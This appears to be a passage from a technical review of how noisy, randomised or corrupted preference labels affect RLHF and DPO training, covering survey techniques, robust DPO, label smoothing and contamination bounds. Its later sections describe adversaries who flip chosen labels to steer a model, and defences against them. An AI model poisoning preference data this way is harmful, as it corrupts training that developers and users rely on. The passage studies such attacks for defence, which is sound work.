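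By that standard, the crosswise model was easily the best method in the prediction game. Its estimate that 15% of players had cheated was also the closest to the true 25%. But only about 7 of those 15 points came from cheats who admitted it (28% of a quarter of the players). The other 8, more than half of the estimate, came from honest players wrongly counted as cheats (10.7% of three quarters).

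Random ticking would produce this pattern. Respondents who give up on the instructions and tick a box at random say "same" half the time, and the correction converts this into an estimated prevalence of 50%. If a share R of respondents do this and the true prevalence is π, the estimate is (1 − R)π + R/2. If 20% tick at random, a behaviour nobody has engaged in appears to have a prevalence of 10%.

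Höglinger and Diekmann's *Uncovering a Blind Spot in Sensitive Question Research* (2017) tested for false positives by asking members of a German survey panel about things that almost none could have experienced. The crosswise model estimated that 8% had received a donated organ and 5% had had Chagas disease, a tropical infection. When asked directly, none of 548 people reported a transplant and two of 547 reported the disease. On a question about school qualifications, which few people would lie about, the crosswise model had a false positive rate of 7%. False negatives almost completely cancelled out these false positives, so comparing the estimate with the true total would not have revealed the errors.

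In *Puzzling Answers to Crosswise Questions*, Walzenbach and Hinz (2023) separated the effects of honesty and random ticking by asking about blood donation, which is admirable but rare. If the crosswise model makes people more honest, fewer should claim to have donated, whereas random ticking should raise the figure. In the German town of Konstanz, 11% said they had donated when asked directly, and 22% did through the crosswise model. Red Cross records imply a true rate below 4%. Respondents who had seen the format in earlier surveys did no better, so unfamiliarity is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

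### The case for the crosswise model

The psychologists Julia Meisters, Adrian Hoffmann and Jochen Musch have defended the crosswise model in several experiments. In one, reported in *Can detailed instructions and comprehension checks increase the validity of crosswise model estimates?* (2020), 2,713 Germans tried to solve three anagrams, the last of them virtually impossible. They could enter a lottery by claiming to have solved all three, and between 57% and 59% did so. The researchers then asked whether they had exaggerated, using a direct question, a crosswise question with brief instructions, or one with detailed instructions and comprehension checks.

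| | Direct | Crosswise, brief | Crosswise, detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated cheating rate | 11.8% | 30.8% | 25.5% |
| False negatives | 81.8% | 56.7% | 66.0% |
| False positives | 2.5% | 14.3% | 13.1% |
| Median time | 9 seconds | 43 seconds | 380 seconds |
| Dropped out | 3.7% | 3.0% | 19.2% |

Better instructions barely changed the overall rate of false positives. Among people with at least 12 years of schooling who passed every check, the rate was 0% (with a standard error of four points). Among less educated people who passed the same checks, it was 25%. False negatives were above 70% in both groups, higher than among everyone who received the detailed instructions. Meisters and colleagues had anticipated that people who understand the format might also be better at using it to hide.

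Even so, the crosswise model did better than direct questioning here. With brief instructions, it classified about 62% of people correctly, against 51% for the direct question, when the two error rates are weighted by the numbers of cheats and honest people. It did worse in the prediction game largely because fewer people had cheated, so there were more honest players to misclassify. At that game's error rates, the crosswise model is more accurate than direct questioning only when more than about 37% of people have done what the question asks about.

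In *Nothing but the truth?*, Hoffmann, Meisters and Musch (2021) asked 1,946 students whether they had crossed the road against a "Don't Walk" sign in front of children, and told half of them to answer so as to make a good impression. That instruction lowered admissions to the direct question but did not affect the crosswise estimate. The researchers attribute this to the crosswise model offering no safe answer, because both "same" and "different" are compatible with having crossed. However, the instruction would also have no effect on people who tick at random.

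In a later experiment, *More than random responding*, Meisters, Hoffmann and Musch (2022) tested more directly for random ticking. They asked about admirable and shameful behaviour, some of it common and some rare. The estimates mostly moved in the direction of greater honesty, which rules out random ticking as the main reason for the model's higher figures, although a small amount may still have occurred. Meisters and colleagues also object that a question about a disease nobody has may seem pointless and invite careless answers.

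Their experiment used an extension that Heck, Hoffmann and Moshagen (2018) proposed in *Detecting nonadherence without loss in efficiency*. Two groups receive harmless questions with different probabilities of a "yes" answer, and the estimates from the two groups should agree. People who always tick "same" make the estimates diverge. But people who tick at random pull both estimates equally towards 50%, so the extension cannot detect them.

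Zaal, Ongena and colleagues (2026), in *Unraveling honest responding*, reviewed experiments published from 2017 to 2021 on ways to get honest answers. Of the 19 that used randomised response or a variant such as the crosswise model, 8 (42%) succeeded. Eight of the 11 that did not came from a single paper designed to show when the technique fails. Without those eight, the success rate is 73%. But only two of the nine experiments on designs without a separate random device, such as the crosswise model, compared the estimate with a known true value. Zaal and colleagues draw no firm conclusion about whether these techniques work, which seems right.

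### Estimating non-compliance with two groups

Non-compliance is often large where researchers have estimated it. Ibbett, Jones and St John (2021), in *Asking sensitive questions in conservation using Randomised Response Techniques*, reviewed 98 studies, a third of them on subjects such as illegal hunting and fishing. Nine studies from other fields had estimated the share of evasive answers for individual questions, which averaged 24.4% and ranged from 0 to 64.9%. Ibbett and colleagues also describe an early experiment in which researchers secretly recorded the random device's outcome and found that 25% of respondents said "no" when they should have said "yes".

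Researchers can estimate evasion without monitoring individual respondents. They randomly divide respondents into two groups and give each group a different probability of a forced "yes". *Modeling Evasive Response Bias in Randomized Response* (Sayed, Cruyff and van der Heijden, 2024) traces the method to a 1998 paper by Clark and Desharnais. *A Comparison of the Cheater Detection and the Unrelated Question Models* (Schröter, Studzinski and colleagues, 2016) used it to ask triathletes about doping, with forced-yes probabilities of 25% and 75%.

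The method assumes three kinds of respondent. A share y follow the instructions and have something to admit, a share n follow them and have nothing to admit, and a share c say "no" whatever happens. If the probability of a forced "yes" is f, the first kind always say "yes", the second kind do so with probability f, and the third never do. The share of yeses is therefore y + fn. Suppose 30% say "yes" in the group with f = 25%, and 60% in the group with f = 75%:

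y + 0.25n = 0.30

y + 0.75n = 0.60

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives 0.5n = 0.30, so n is 60%. Then y is 15%, and the remaining 25% always say "no".

An analyst who had only the first group and assumed full compliance would estimate (0.30 − 0.25)/0.75, or under 7%, instead of 15%. The same calculation for the second group gives −60%, which is obviously wrong. The 15% is only a lower limit on the behaviour, because the method doesn't reveal what the people who always say "no" have done. If all of them are hiding the behaviour, the true figure is 40%.

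The method assumes that everyone else follows the instructions exactly, that the device has its stated probabilities, and that the same share of people evade in both groups. The two observed rates are just enough to determine the three shares, which must add up to one, so no data remain to test these assumptions. The last assumption could easily fail, because a higher chance of a forced "yes" protects people better. Suppose 5% of people have something to admit and would deny it in the first group, but would trust the stronger protection in the second and follow the instructions. The second group's yes rate then rises to 65%, and the estimate of y falls from 15% to 12.5%, although more people have told the truth.

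The share of respondents who always say "no" is also larger than the share whose answers break the instructions, because the instructions would have required many of them to say "no" anyway. Sayed and colleagues give an example in which 20% always say "no", but fewer than 5% of all respondents give an answer that breaks the instructions.

### Raters or software as the randomiser

For preference labels, the damage depends on what non-compliant raters do. Suppose that 80% of raters prefer response A, raters are told to reverse one label in four, and a quarter of the raters on each side ignore this instruction. If those raters always report their true preference, the correction formula estimates that 87.5% prefer A. If they choose at random, the estimate is 72.5%. If they always report B, perhaps because A is the politically awkward choice, it is 47.5%. The guarantees for randomised response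 cover none of these cases, because they require the actual flip rate and the developer knows only the intended one.

Software runs the mechanism as designed, and raters don't have to follow odd instructions hundreds of times. But they do have to enter their real preference and trust the software to reverse it at the stated rate and keep no copy. Ibbett and colleagues cite research in which people trusted automated randomisers less because they feared manipulation and a loss of anonymity. When Ibbett and colleagues compared results across studies, however, the type of device made no significant difference. A rater who distrusts the software can still enter a false preference, which the software will then randomise at the stated rate.

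As a compromise, software can randomise the response while the rater keeps the real answer private. In a Dutch doping survey that Sayed and colleagues analysed, the words "yes" and "no" rapidly swapped places between a circle and a square until the respondent pressed a stop button. The respondent then reported which shape held their true answer. The software put "yes" in the circle with a probability of five in six. Using their preferred models, Sayed and colleagues still estimated that 6.4% of respondents always gave the evasive answer. Respondents also had to trust that nobody recorded the final positions.

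For most preference data, it is probably better to have software flip the answers than to ask raters to do it. When people randomise their own answers, many of the errors seem to come from confusion, since false positives appeared even on the question about school qualifications. Raters also have less to hide in most comparisons of chatbot answers than in questions about cheating or doping. On political or personal prompts, where distrust matters more, a developer could publish the code that runs on raters' devices and randomly assign raters to two different flip rates. If the corrected preferences differed between the groups by more than chance would explain, the raters would probably be adjusting their answers to the level of protection. Matching results would not rule out dishonest answers, because raters in both groups might be hiding the same preferences.

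## Ordinary preference data with an assumed flip rate

Most preference labels are not deliberately randomised, but raters still make mistakes. A developer can treat those mistakes as if they were random flips at a known rate, and apply the correction for machine-flipped labels unchanged. But nobody chose the flip rate, so the developer has to guess or tune it.

Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, worked out this approach for DPO, which fits the AI to the labels directly.

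### Robust DPO and label smoothing

Developers usually want an AI that earns high reward without straying far from a reference model, and a number β sets the penalty for straying. The AI that does best on this objective gives each response a probability proportional to

π_ref(response) · exp(reward/β),

where π_ref is the reference model's probability. Solving for the reward gives β · log(π/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term is the same for both responses, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry model compares them. What remains is the margin

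h = β[log(π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)) − log(π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected))].

DPO trains the AI to minimise the average of −log σ(h). With β = 0.1, if training doubles the probability of the chosen response and halves that of the rejected one, the margin h is 0.14.

Robust DPO puts this margin into the debiased loss. For an AI with d adjustable weights on known features, Ray Chowdhury and colleagues bound the error in the weights by a constant times

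1/[γβ(1 − 2η)] · √(d/n),

where γ again measures how flat the logistic curve becomes. The factor 1/(1 − 2η) is the same one that privacy introduced. Robust DPO therefore needs about 1.6 times as many labels at a flip rate of 10%, and 25 times as many at 40%. The theorem also covers neural networks, but their bound includes a term that more data does not remove.

Before robust DPO, practitioners used label smoothing, which Eric Mitchell adapted to DPO in 2023. It treats every label as correct with weight 1 − η and reversed with weight η, where η is the assumed flip rate. Robust DPO also assumes a flip rate, but the two methods move the estimate in opposite directions. If a share q of the labels favours A, label smoothing converges on η + (1 − 2η)q, the same share that would result from flipping the labels again at rate η. For example, if 80% of considered judgements favour A and a quarter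 of the labels are flipped at random, 65% of recorded labels favour A. With η set to 0.25, robust DPO raises the 65% to 80%, and label smoothing lowers it to 57.5%.

The training updates differ in the same way. Ordinary DPO weights each label by ψ, the probability the current model gives the opposite choice. Robust DPO uses ψ + η/(1 − 2η), and label smoothing uses ψ − η. At η = 0.4, robust DPO adds 2 to ψ, which never exceeds 1. It therefore moves the model strongly towards every label, right or wrong, and relies on the right ones being more common. Label smoothing stops moving the model towards a label once ψ falls to η, which keeps a flexible model from inflating its margins on labels it has memorised.

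### Tuning the "known" rate

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues first tested robust DPO on labels they had flipped themselves. A GPT-2 Large model wrote four continuations of the opening words of each film review, and a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. The researchers took 10,000 pairs with clearly different scores for training and reversed 40% of the labels at random. After 1,000 training steps, the average reward was 0.99 for robust DPO, 0.88 for ordinary DPO and 0.83 for label smoothing. Ordinary DPO on the original labels also reached 0.99. At a 40% flip rate, 10,000 labels carry about as much information as 400 clean ones, which was evidently enough to learn to write a positive review. Label smoothing did help when the researchers trained a separate reward model instead, raising the average reward from 0.78 to 0.87, and the debiased loss raised it to 0.94.

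The flip rate in Anthropic's dialogue data was unknown, so the researchers tried 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and kept 0.1 because that model agreed best with the labels on part of the test set. They also used 0.1 for label smoothing, without a separate search. An AI judge compared each trained model's answers with the dataset's preferred responses. Robust DPO improved the win rate over the starting model by 24.3%, ordinary DPO by 22.2% and label smoothing by 18.3%. With a larger Llama-2 model and GPT-4 as the judge, the improvements were 51.2%, 45.8% and 39.2%.

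The theorem assumes η is known, but in practice the researchers propose tuning it by cross-validation, which means training with several rates and keeping the one that does best on held-out data. *Perplexity-aware Correction for Robust Alignment with Noisy Preferences* describes this tuning as relying on clean validation data, but in the dialogue test the held-out labels came from the same dataset as the training labels and could contain the same errors. Accuracy on such labels cannot be used to estimate the flip rate, because it depends only on which response the model ranks first, and with enough data every assumed rate below one half leads to the same ranking of each pair. The 0.1 is therefore the setting that trained best, and is weak evidence of how often the raters were wrong.

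### The effect of a wrong rate

Write η for the actual flip rate and η′ for the assumed one. The corrected estimate p̂ then satisfies

p̂ − ½ = (p − ½) · (1 − 2η)/(1 − 2η′).

The table applies this to a true preference of 80% and an actual flip rate of 25%.

| Assumed rate | Estimated preference for A | Implied lead of A in reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65% | 0.62 |
| 0.1 | 69% | 0.79 |
| 0.25 (correct) | 80% | 1.39 |
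| 0.3 | 87.5% | 1.95 |
| 0.35 | 100% | infinite |
| 0.4 | 125% | impossible |

Assuming too low a flip rate leaves the estimated preference too weak, while assuming too high a rate exaggerates it. Above 35%, the estimate is no longer a probability. If a developer had many labels for each pair, the most lopsided pair would set a ceiling on the flip rate, since a uniform rate cannot exceed the less popular response's share of the votes. Training sets usually have one label per pair, so the developer never sees an impossible estimate such as 125%. The debiased loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so training increases A's lead until something else stops it.

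Even when the assumed flip rate is sensible, the correction can also reduce accuracy if the data are hard to learn from. Kong and colleagues flipped between 10% and 40% of the labels in two datasets and trained phi-2, a small language model. On Golden HH, where the better response is easy to recognise, robust DPO was 85% accurate with 40% of labels flipped, compared with 55% for ordinary DPO. On conversations from OpenAssistant, robust DPO did worse than ordinary DPO at every flip rate, with 64% against 67% at the lowest rate and 45% against 52% at the highest. A plausible reason is that the labels are harder to predict from the text of these conversations, so the larger updates mostly amplify noise.

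### The unbiased losses of 2026

Later researchers extended the correction to other training methods and other kinds of error. *Inducing Robustness in a 2-dimensional Direct Preference Optimisation Paradigm* (Shashidhar, Ritik and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to a version of DPO that scores each segment of a response on five qualities, such as clarity and safety. It assumes random errors in the segment scores, rather than flips, and these errors are assumed to always narrow the gap between the two responses.

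In July 2026, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, presented a loss for reward models and a matching one for DPO. Both have the form

−log[(e^h + a)/(e^h + 1)], with a = η/(1 − η).

Multiplying the fraction by 1 − η gives (1 − 2η)σ(h) + η, so the new loss is the ordinary likelihood with the flip rate built in, apart from a constant that does not affect training. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues had considered this loss for DPO but set it aside because its average differs from the clean loss. Weng and colleagues showed that it does just as well for private labels. Its practical advantage is that it levels off for labels that strongly contradict the model, whereas robust DPO keeps pushing the model towards them.

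Wang and colleagues also prove that overestimating the flip rate does no harm, and recommend a = 0.8 as a default, which corresponds to an assumed flip rate of 44%. Their result differs from the table above because their proof treats every true preference as certain, as if all careful raters would choose the same response. The correct margin is then infinite, and assuming too high a rate still produces an infinite margin. The result doesn't hold if careful raters would disagree. At an assumed rate of 44%, the loss treats any recorded majority above 56% as unanimous. It would turn the 80% preference in the table into certainty, and would do the same to a 60–40 split recorded without errors. The default is therefore better suited to questions with one right answer than to questions of taste.

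In the experiments, GPT-5 compared each trained model's responses with those of the starting model. The table gives the win rates for a three-billion-parameter Llama model on Anthropic's dialogues and on summaries of Reddit posts. IPO, also in the table, is a variant of DPO that uses a squared-error loss and assumes no flips.

| Method | Dialogue, no added flips | Dialogue, 40% added | Summaries, no added flips | Summaries, 40% added |
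|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 85.4% | 69.8% | 72.2% | 56.1% |
| Label smoothing | 85.3% | 70.9% | 69.6% | 57.0% |
| IPO | 85.6% | 80.0% | 86.5% | 69.3% |
| Robust DPO | 88.0% | 84.4% | 85.9% | 77.3% |
| New loss | 90.8% | 85.6% | 86.3% | 77.2% |

With 40% added flips, both corrections clearly beat ordinary DPO, and for this model the new loss had little or no advantage over robust DPO. For a smaller Qwen model on dialogue, the new loss did better, with 73.0% against 68.1%. Wang and colleagues attribute the gains without added flips to errors already in the data. That is doubtful, because IPO matched the corrected methods on summaries without correcting for flips. The researchers trained for three passes through the data, so any loss that restrains overfitting might have helped as much.

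The new loss also improved a full RLHF run. With 40% added flips in the dialogue data, the Qwen model won 56.5% of comparisons when its reward model was trained with the new loss and 48.5% when it was trained with the ordinary one.

### Direction without strength

If the same flip rate η, below one half, applies to every item, a developer who makes no correction still learns the direction of each preference but not its exact strength, as with machine-flipped labels. Of any two pairs, the one with the stronger preference still has the larger recorded share.

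In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) flipped 30% of the labels in four public datasets and trained reward models with 350 million to seven billion parameters on them. The models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy, but their predicted probabilities moved towards 50%. On the UltraFeedback dataset, the average gap between the model's confidence and its actual success rate fell from 0.183 to 0.086, because the model trained on the original labels had been overconfident. A correction that restores the strength of preferences could also restore that overconfidence.

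The damage grows quickly as the flip rate approaches one half. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024) found that, below a flip rate of 30%, each ten-point increase in noise lowered performance by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. This fits the arithmetic, since n labels with flip rate η carry about as much information as (1 − 2η)²n clean ones. Raising the flip rate from zero to 10% removes 36% of the information, while raising it from 40% to 45% removes 75% of what remained.

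For pairs with a small lead in reward, the flips multiply the lead by about 1 − 2η. A developer can compensate for this without knowing η by tuning β, since halving β doubles the effect of a given lead on the AI. But large leads shrink proportionally more, which can change the order of responses that nobody compared directly. Suppose A leads C by 4.5 points, B leads D by 2, and D leads C by 2, so that A is half a point better than B. If raters compare only those three pairs and a quarter of the labels are flipped, A's lead over C looks like 1.07. Each lead of 2 looks like 0.80, which puts B ahead of C by 1.60 and therefore ahead of A. Reward models constantly make such indirect comparisons, so even a uniform flip rate can reverse some rankings.

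### Flip rates that vary between items

If the flip rate exceeds one half on some items, the recorded majority on those items is reversed. Suppose raters are wrong 10% of the time on nine tenths of the items and 70% of the time on the remaining tenth, perhaps because those items contain a convincing falsehood. The average flip rate is 16%. On a misleading item where 80% of considered judgements favour A, only 38% of the recorded labels do. A developer who corrects for the average flip rate estimates 32%, which is further from the true 80% than the uncorrected 38%.

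Wang and colleagues tested one kind of variation in the flip rate by flipping labels more often on pairs that a reward model scored similarly. At an average rate of 40%, the smaller Qwen model won 68.0% of comparisons with the new loss, 63.7% with robust DPO and 56.4% with ordinary DPO, all somewhat worse than under uniform flips. This variation is mild because it places most errors where the choice matters least. Wang and colleagues also argue that a single assumed rate is enough if it is at least as high as every item's rate. That argument again assumes that true preferences are certain, and it requires every item's rate to be below one half.

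Real flip rates can exceed one half. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) compared human labels with the true reward in two datasets about a simulated robot hand handling a pen. The labels contradicted the reward 60% of the time in one dataset and 55% in the other. The raters may have misjudged the movements or judged something the reward doesn't measure. Either way, a correction that assumes a rate below one half would, on average, strengthen the wrong preferences.

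### Published estimates of noise

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, estimate a noise rate of 39% for Anthropic's dialogue data, one of the most widely used preference datasets. They ran Cleanlab, a program that compares labels with a classifier's predictions and flags labels that conflict with a confident prediction. It flagged 125,334 of 321,600 samples. Their estimates for other datasets ranged from 1.4% for PKU-SafeRLHF to 48% for a collection of preferences from Reddit.

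These figures measure disagreement between the labels and a classifier, and a weak classifier disagrees with many correct labels. When Jiang and colleagues trained on Anthropic's data without privacy noise, their model matched only 64.8% of the test labels, so a flag rate near 39% doesn't necessarily mean that 39% of the labels are wrong. The number of samples is about twice the number of comparisons in the dataset, which suggests that Pan and colleagues classified each response separately as good or bad. If so, the classifier's input did not show when raters had chosen a mediocre answer because the alternative was worse. If the 48% for the Reddit data were the flip rate, 355,000 labels would carry about as much information as 700 clean ones.

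A low flag rate is not reassuring either, because a classifier trained on biased labels learns the bias and agrees with those labels. Pan and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem when they say their method may struggle when noise resembles the patterns in clean data.

Wang and colleagues write that noisy pairs usually make up 20% to 40% of real datasets, citing *Impact of Preference Noise*. People disagree at similar rates. Shen and colleagues quote agreement of 76% for summaries and 73% for general instructions, which leaves 24% and 27% disagreement. If every pair had one right answer and raters erred independently, 27% disagreement would imply an error rate of 16%. But if careful raters were split 84 to 16 on every pair, two of them would disagree just as often without either making a mistake.

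Shen and colleagues' experiments leave the same ambiguity. As they flipped more labels, predictions for Anthropic's data moved towards 50% unusually quickly, which they take as a sign that the labels were already noisier. But they also found that the two responses in each pair were often very similar, which would make preferences weak even with perfect raters.

For most datasets, nobody can measure even the disagreement between raters, because few public datasets have several labels per item. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026), which uses disagreement as evidence of how reliable each label is, tested its method on only two datasets for this reason, and only one of them identifies the individual raters.

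Where researchers have repeated ratings, the errors do not look like symmetric random flips. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. With enough ratings per prompt, symmetric flips at a rate below one half would almost never reverse a majority.

### The limits of tests with injected flips

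Most of the evidence for these corrections comes from datasets in which researchers flipped labels at random, so the errors fit the assumption behind the method. Wang and colleagues point out that the total error rate is still unknown, because the original labels contain errors too. If 20% of the labels were already wrong and the researchers independently flip 40% of all labels, 44% end up wrong, and the data contain about a third as much information as they would at a 40% error rate.

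Unlike a shared bias, random flips also have no pattern for a model to learn. Suppose 20% of the labels in one dataset are flipped at random, and 20% in another are wrong because raters choose the longer answer when they cannot check the facts. A model trained on enough of the first dataset can get every item right, yet it will agree with only 80% of held-out labels from the same source. A model trained on the second can learn the raters' habit and agree with every held-out label, so it would score higher on the usual accuracy test despite being wrong on 20% of the items.

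## A limited share of labels corrupted in an unknown way

A developer who cannot justify a specific flip rate may still believe that most labels are sound. They can state this as an assumption using Peter Huber's contamination model, in which each label has a probability α, below one half, of coming from an unknown source. That source could be a bored rater who always clicks the left-hand answer, a software fault or an organised campaign.

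If a share p of intended labels favours response A, and a share b of the bad source's labels does, the recorded share is

q = (1 − α)p + αb.

When labels are flipped at random at a known rate, p is the only unknown in the corresponding formula. Here b is also unknown, and it can vary between pairs of responses.

### The error floor for one proportion

Let α be 5%. Suppose that 60% of intended labels favour A and the bad source always reports A. The recorded share is 0.95 × 60% + 5% = 62%. Suppose instead that 65.3% of intended labels favour A and the bad source never reports A. The recorded share is 0.95 × 65.3%, which is also about 62%.

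In general, two true shares p₁ and p₂ produce the same recorded share when (1 − α)p₁ + α = (1 − α)p₂, which gives

p₂ − p₁ = α/(1 − α).

In both cases, every label is an independent draw with the same probability of favouring A, so an analyst cannot tell the cases apart, however large the dataset. The distances from any estimate t to p₁ and p₂ add up to at least the gap p₂ − p₁, so any method has an expected error of at least half that gap in one of the two cases. For α = 5%, the gap is 5.3 points and the lower bound on the error is 2.6 points.

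Once a pair has about 1/α² labels, or 400 in this example, the typical sampling error is already as small as the floor, so further labels bring little improvement.

How much the corruption matters depends on the pair of responses being compared. If up to 5% of labels are corrupted (α = 5%), a recorded majority above 52.5% is enough to establish which response people prefer. But if the recorded share is 95%, the true share could be anywhere from 94.7% to 100%, and the implied difference in reward between the two responses could be anywhere from 2.9 to infinity.

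### Corruption before and after the privacy flip

Weng and colleagues combine contamination with the random flips that protect privacy. They bound the shortfall in reward by a constant times

κ · [c(ε) · √(log(N/δ)/n) + α]

if the corruption happens before the machine flips the labels, and by a constant times

κ · [c(ε) · √(log(N/δ)/n) + c(ε) · α]

if it happens afterwards. In both bounds, only the first term vanishes as n grows.

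The order matters because the correction magnifies any corruption that comes after the machine. Suppose again that 60% of intended labels favour A, that α is 5% and that the bad source always reports A. If the corruption comes first, the machine receives labels that favour A 62% of the time, and the correction returns 62%, an error of two points. If the corruption comes second, the machine turns the 60% into 54.6% at ε = 1, and the bad source raises this to 56.9%. The correction then magnifies the extra 2.3 points as if the machine had weakened them, and returns 64.9%, an error of almost five points. In the bounds, the corruption term is 0.05 in the first case and about 0.11 in the second.

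A rater who enters wrong answers into working software corrupts labels before the flip, while someone who sends fabricated reports straight to the developer's server corrupts them after it. Strong privacy makes the second kind of attack much easier because it keeps genuine reports close to evenly split, whatever the raters think. At ε = 0.1, between 47.5% and 52.5% of genuine reports favour A. If the raters unanimously prefer A but 5% of all reports are fabricated in favour of B, only 49.9% of reports favour A, so the corrected estimate favours B.

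These bounds improve on those in *SquareχPO* (2025), where the corruption terms were √α and √(c(ε)α), or 0.22 and 0.33 for α = 5% and ε = 1. Both papers use the same training method, and only the analysis changed. Under Huber's model, corruption moves the expected label for each item by an amount proportional to α, so it adds only α² to the squared error, whereas the earlier proof used a bound of α. *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* had already shown, for linear reward models, that corruption after the flip is harder to handle than corruption before it.

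The method codes each label as +1 or −1, multiplies it by c(ε) and fits the result by least squares. It uses neither α nor the order of events. This works because a label with only two possible values cannot be extreme. One absurd figure can ruin an average of reported incomes, but a false preference label has no more weight than a true one. The developer still needs a value of α to know how large the remaining error might be. Weng and colleagues leave open whether a comparable guarantee holds for the usual logarithmic loss, which has no upper limit.

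The lower bounds show that the terms α and c(ε)α are unavoidable, but they do not include κ, the factor for the range of rewards and the coverage of the data. In the upper bound, κ also multiplies the corruption term, so poor coverage could turn 5% contamination into a much larger loss of reward. The paper's experiments do not measure this effect because they involve only privacy noise.

### Attackers who choose which labels to change

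In Huber's model, every label has the same chance of being corrupted, so the damage is spread evenly. An attacker who can read the dataset can cause more error by concentrating the corruption on a few items. Moving the preference share by five points on every item gives a root-mean-square error of five points. Moving it by 100 points on 5% of the items, a complete reversal, and leaving the rest alone gives an error of √0.05, or about 22 points. This is why √α, where α is the corrupted share, tends to appear in results about attackers who choose their targets.

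*Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2026) considers an attacker who can inspect the data and then alter up to a share α of the comparisons, changing both the labels and the descriptions of the two behaviours. The method fits a reward model, discards the share α of comparisons that fit worst, refits on the remainder and repeats until the fit stops improving. It then builds a set of reward models compatible with the data and chooses behaviour that does well even under an unfavourable one.

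The guarantee depends on coverage. If the comparisons vary in every direction that the reward model can represent, the shortfall is roughly proportional to α, because sound comparisons constrain every weight that the attacker tries to move. This rough proportionality omits some factors, one of which is about ten when α is 5% and the chance of failure is 5%. Under two weaker coverage conditions, the shortfall is proportional to √α or to the fourth root of α. The developer has to supply α. Mandal and colleagues report only preliminary simulations in a grid world and leave tests on large language models to future work.

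*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) applies the idea of discarding data to DPO. The attacker flips selected labels to steer the model towards a particular output, and the defence removes the K pairs with the greatest impact on training. A softer version keeps every pair but gives the high-impact ones less weight.

Other methods assume a limit on how far the recorded data as a whole is from clean data, and train for the worst case within that distance. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) contrasts them with methods that assume a noise model, which may be unrealistic. It proposes a worst-case method that is meant to be less conservative.

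### A fixed number of flips

In *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, Ni and Lai (2026) limit the number of corrupted labels instead of the share. An AI acts for T rounds, and after each round a person compares what it did with a fixed reference. An adversary sees the true label and may reverse it, up to F times in total. The AI's score is the average of its worst outcomes, such as the worst fifth.

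A single false label on an unfamiliar kind of comparison can move the reward estimate a long way. Ni and Lai's method gives such comparisons less weight, and sets the weight before the label arrives so that the adversary cannot influence it. Each false label can then move the estimate by at most a fixed amount, and F false labels by at most F times that amount. The total shortfall over T rounds is at most a term that grows with √T plus a term proportional to F. If F stays fixed as T grows, the average shortfall per round goes to zero. If the adversary can corrupt a constant share of rounds, F grows with T and an error floor returns. Judging the AI by the worst fifth of its outcomes multiplies the F term by five but the √T term by only √5, because the adversary can target the rare outcomes that count most.

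The developer must know an upper limit on F. In a small simulated task with 6,000 rounds and 20 flips, the total shortfall averaged between 2,603 and 2,700, depending on the type of attack. A version that allowed for the same number of flips but weighted all comparisons equally had a shortfall of 5,367 to 5,505.

A third version did not account for corruption and sometimes had a smaller shortfall than either of the others. But with 80 flips, or 1.3% of the labels, its confidence sets failed to contain the true reward throughout the run in all ten trials. The simulation therefore shows that a version can perform well without reliably measuring how well it performs, and that very few false labels were enough to make that measurement unreliable.

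### Capping the influence of surprising labels

*Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Bukharin, Hong and colleagues, 2024) allows for a separate error in each label. Its method, R³M, assumes that the probability of the recorded choice is σ(h + δ), where h is the true reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, and δ is a shift that is zero for most labels. Training estimates the rewards and the shifts together, and adds a penalty of λ|δ| to the loss for each label.

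The best shift δ is zero if h is at least log(1/λ − 1), and otherwise just large enough to bring h + δ up to that value. In ordinary training, a label affects the model with strength ψ, the probability that the model gives to the opposite choice. Substituting the best shift into the training update shows that in R³M the strength is ψ or λ, whichever is smaller. A label that flatly contradicts the model therefore still affects it, but with strength at most λ.

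Bukharin and colleagues prove that if s of the n labels have a shift, the squared error in reward is at most a constant times (s + m)/n, where m is the number of separate rewards to estimate. The error vanishes if s grows more slowly than n. If s is a fixed share α of n, an error of order √α remains. But the theorem sets the penalty so high that the cap equals 1, which ψ never exceeds, so every estimated shift is zero and the method is the same as ordinary training. The theorem bounds the error of ordinary reward models under sparse corruption, but does not show that R³M improves on them.

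The evidence for R³M is experimental. In one set of experiments, the researchers trained simulated robots and reversed the labels on the pairs with the largest true difference in reward, which a person should find easiest to judge. The table gives results for Ant, a four-legged robot, as a fraction of what training on the true reward achieves.

| Labels reversed | Ordinary training | R³M |
|---|---|---|
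| 6.25% | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| 12.5% | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| 25% | 0.21 | 0.26 |

R³M helped a little at every level, but neither method held up when the clearest quarter of the labels were reversed. In language tests with Llama-2 and no added errors, an AI judge preferred the model trained with R³M to its starting version 64.1% of the time on dialogue and 62.1% on summaries. For ordinary DPO, the figures were 59.9% and 57.7%. With 800 test prompts per task, these four-point gaps suggest that R³M does better but do not establish it. The developer does not have to specify the number of bad labels but does have to tune λ, which largely determines how many labels R³M treats as bad.

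### Ignoring surprising labels altogether

Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, argue that a label's influence should fall to zero as the model's probability for that label approaches zero, rather than merely being capped. Statisticians call this the redescending property. They show that ordinary DPO, label smoothing and robust DPO all lack it. Their loss, Hölder-DPO, multiplies a label's influence by σ(h)^γ, the model's probability for that label raised to the power γ. With their default of γ = 2, a label with a probability of 10% keeps one hundredth of its influence.

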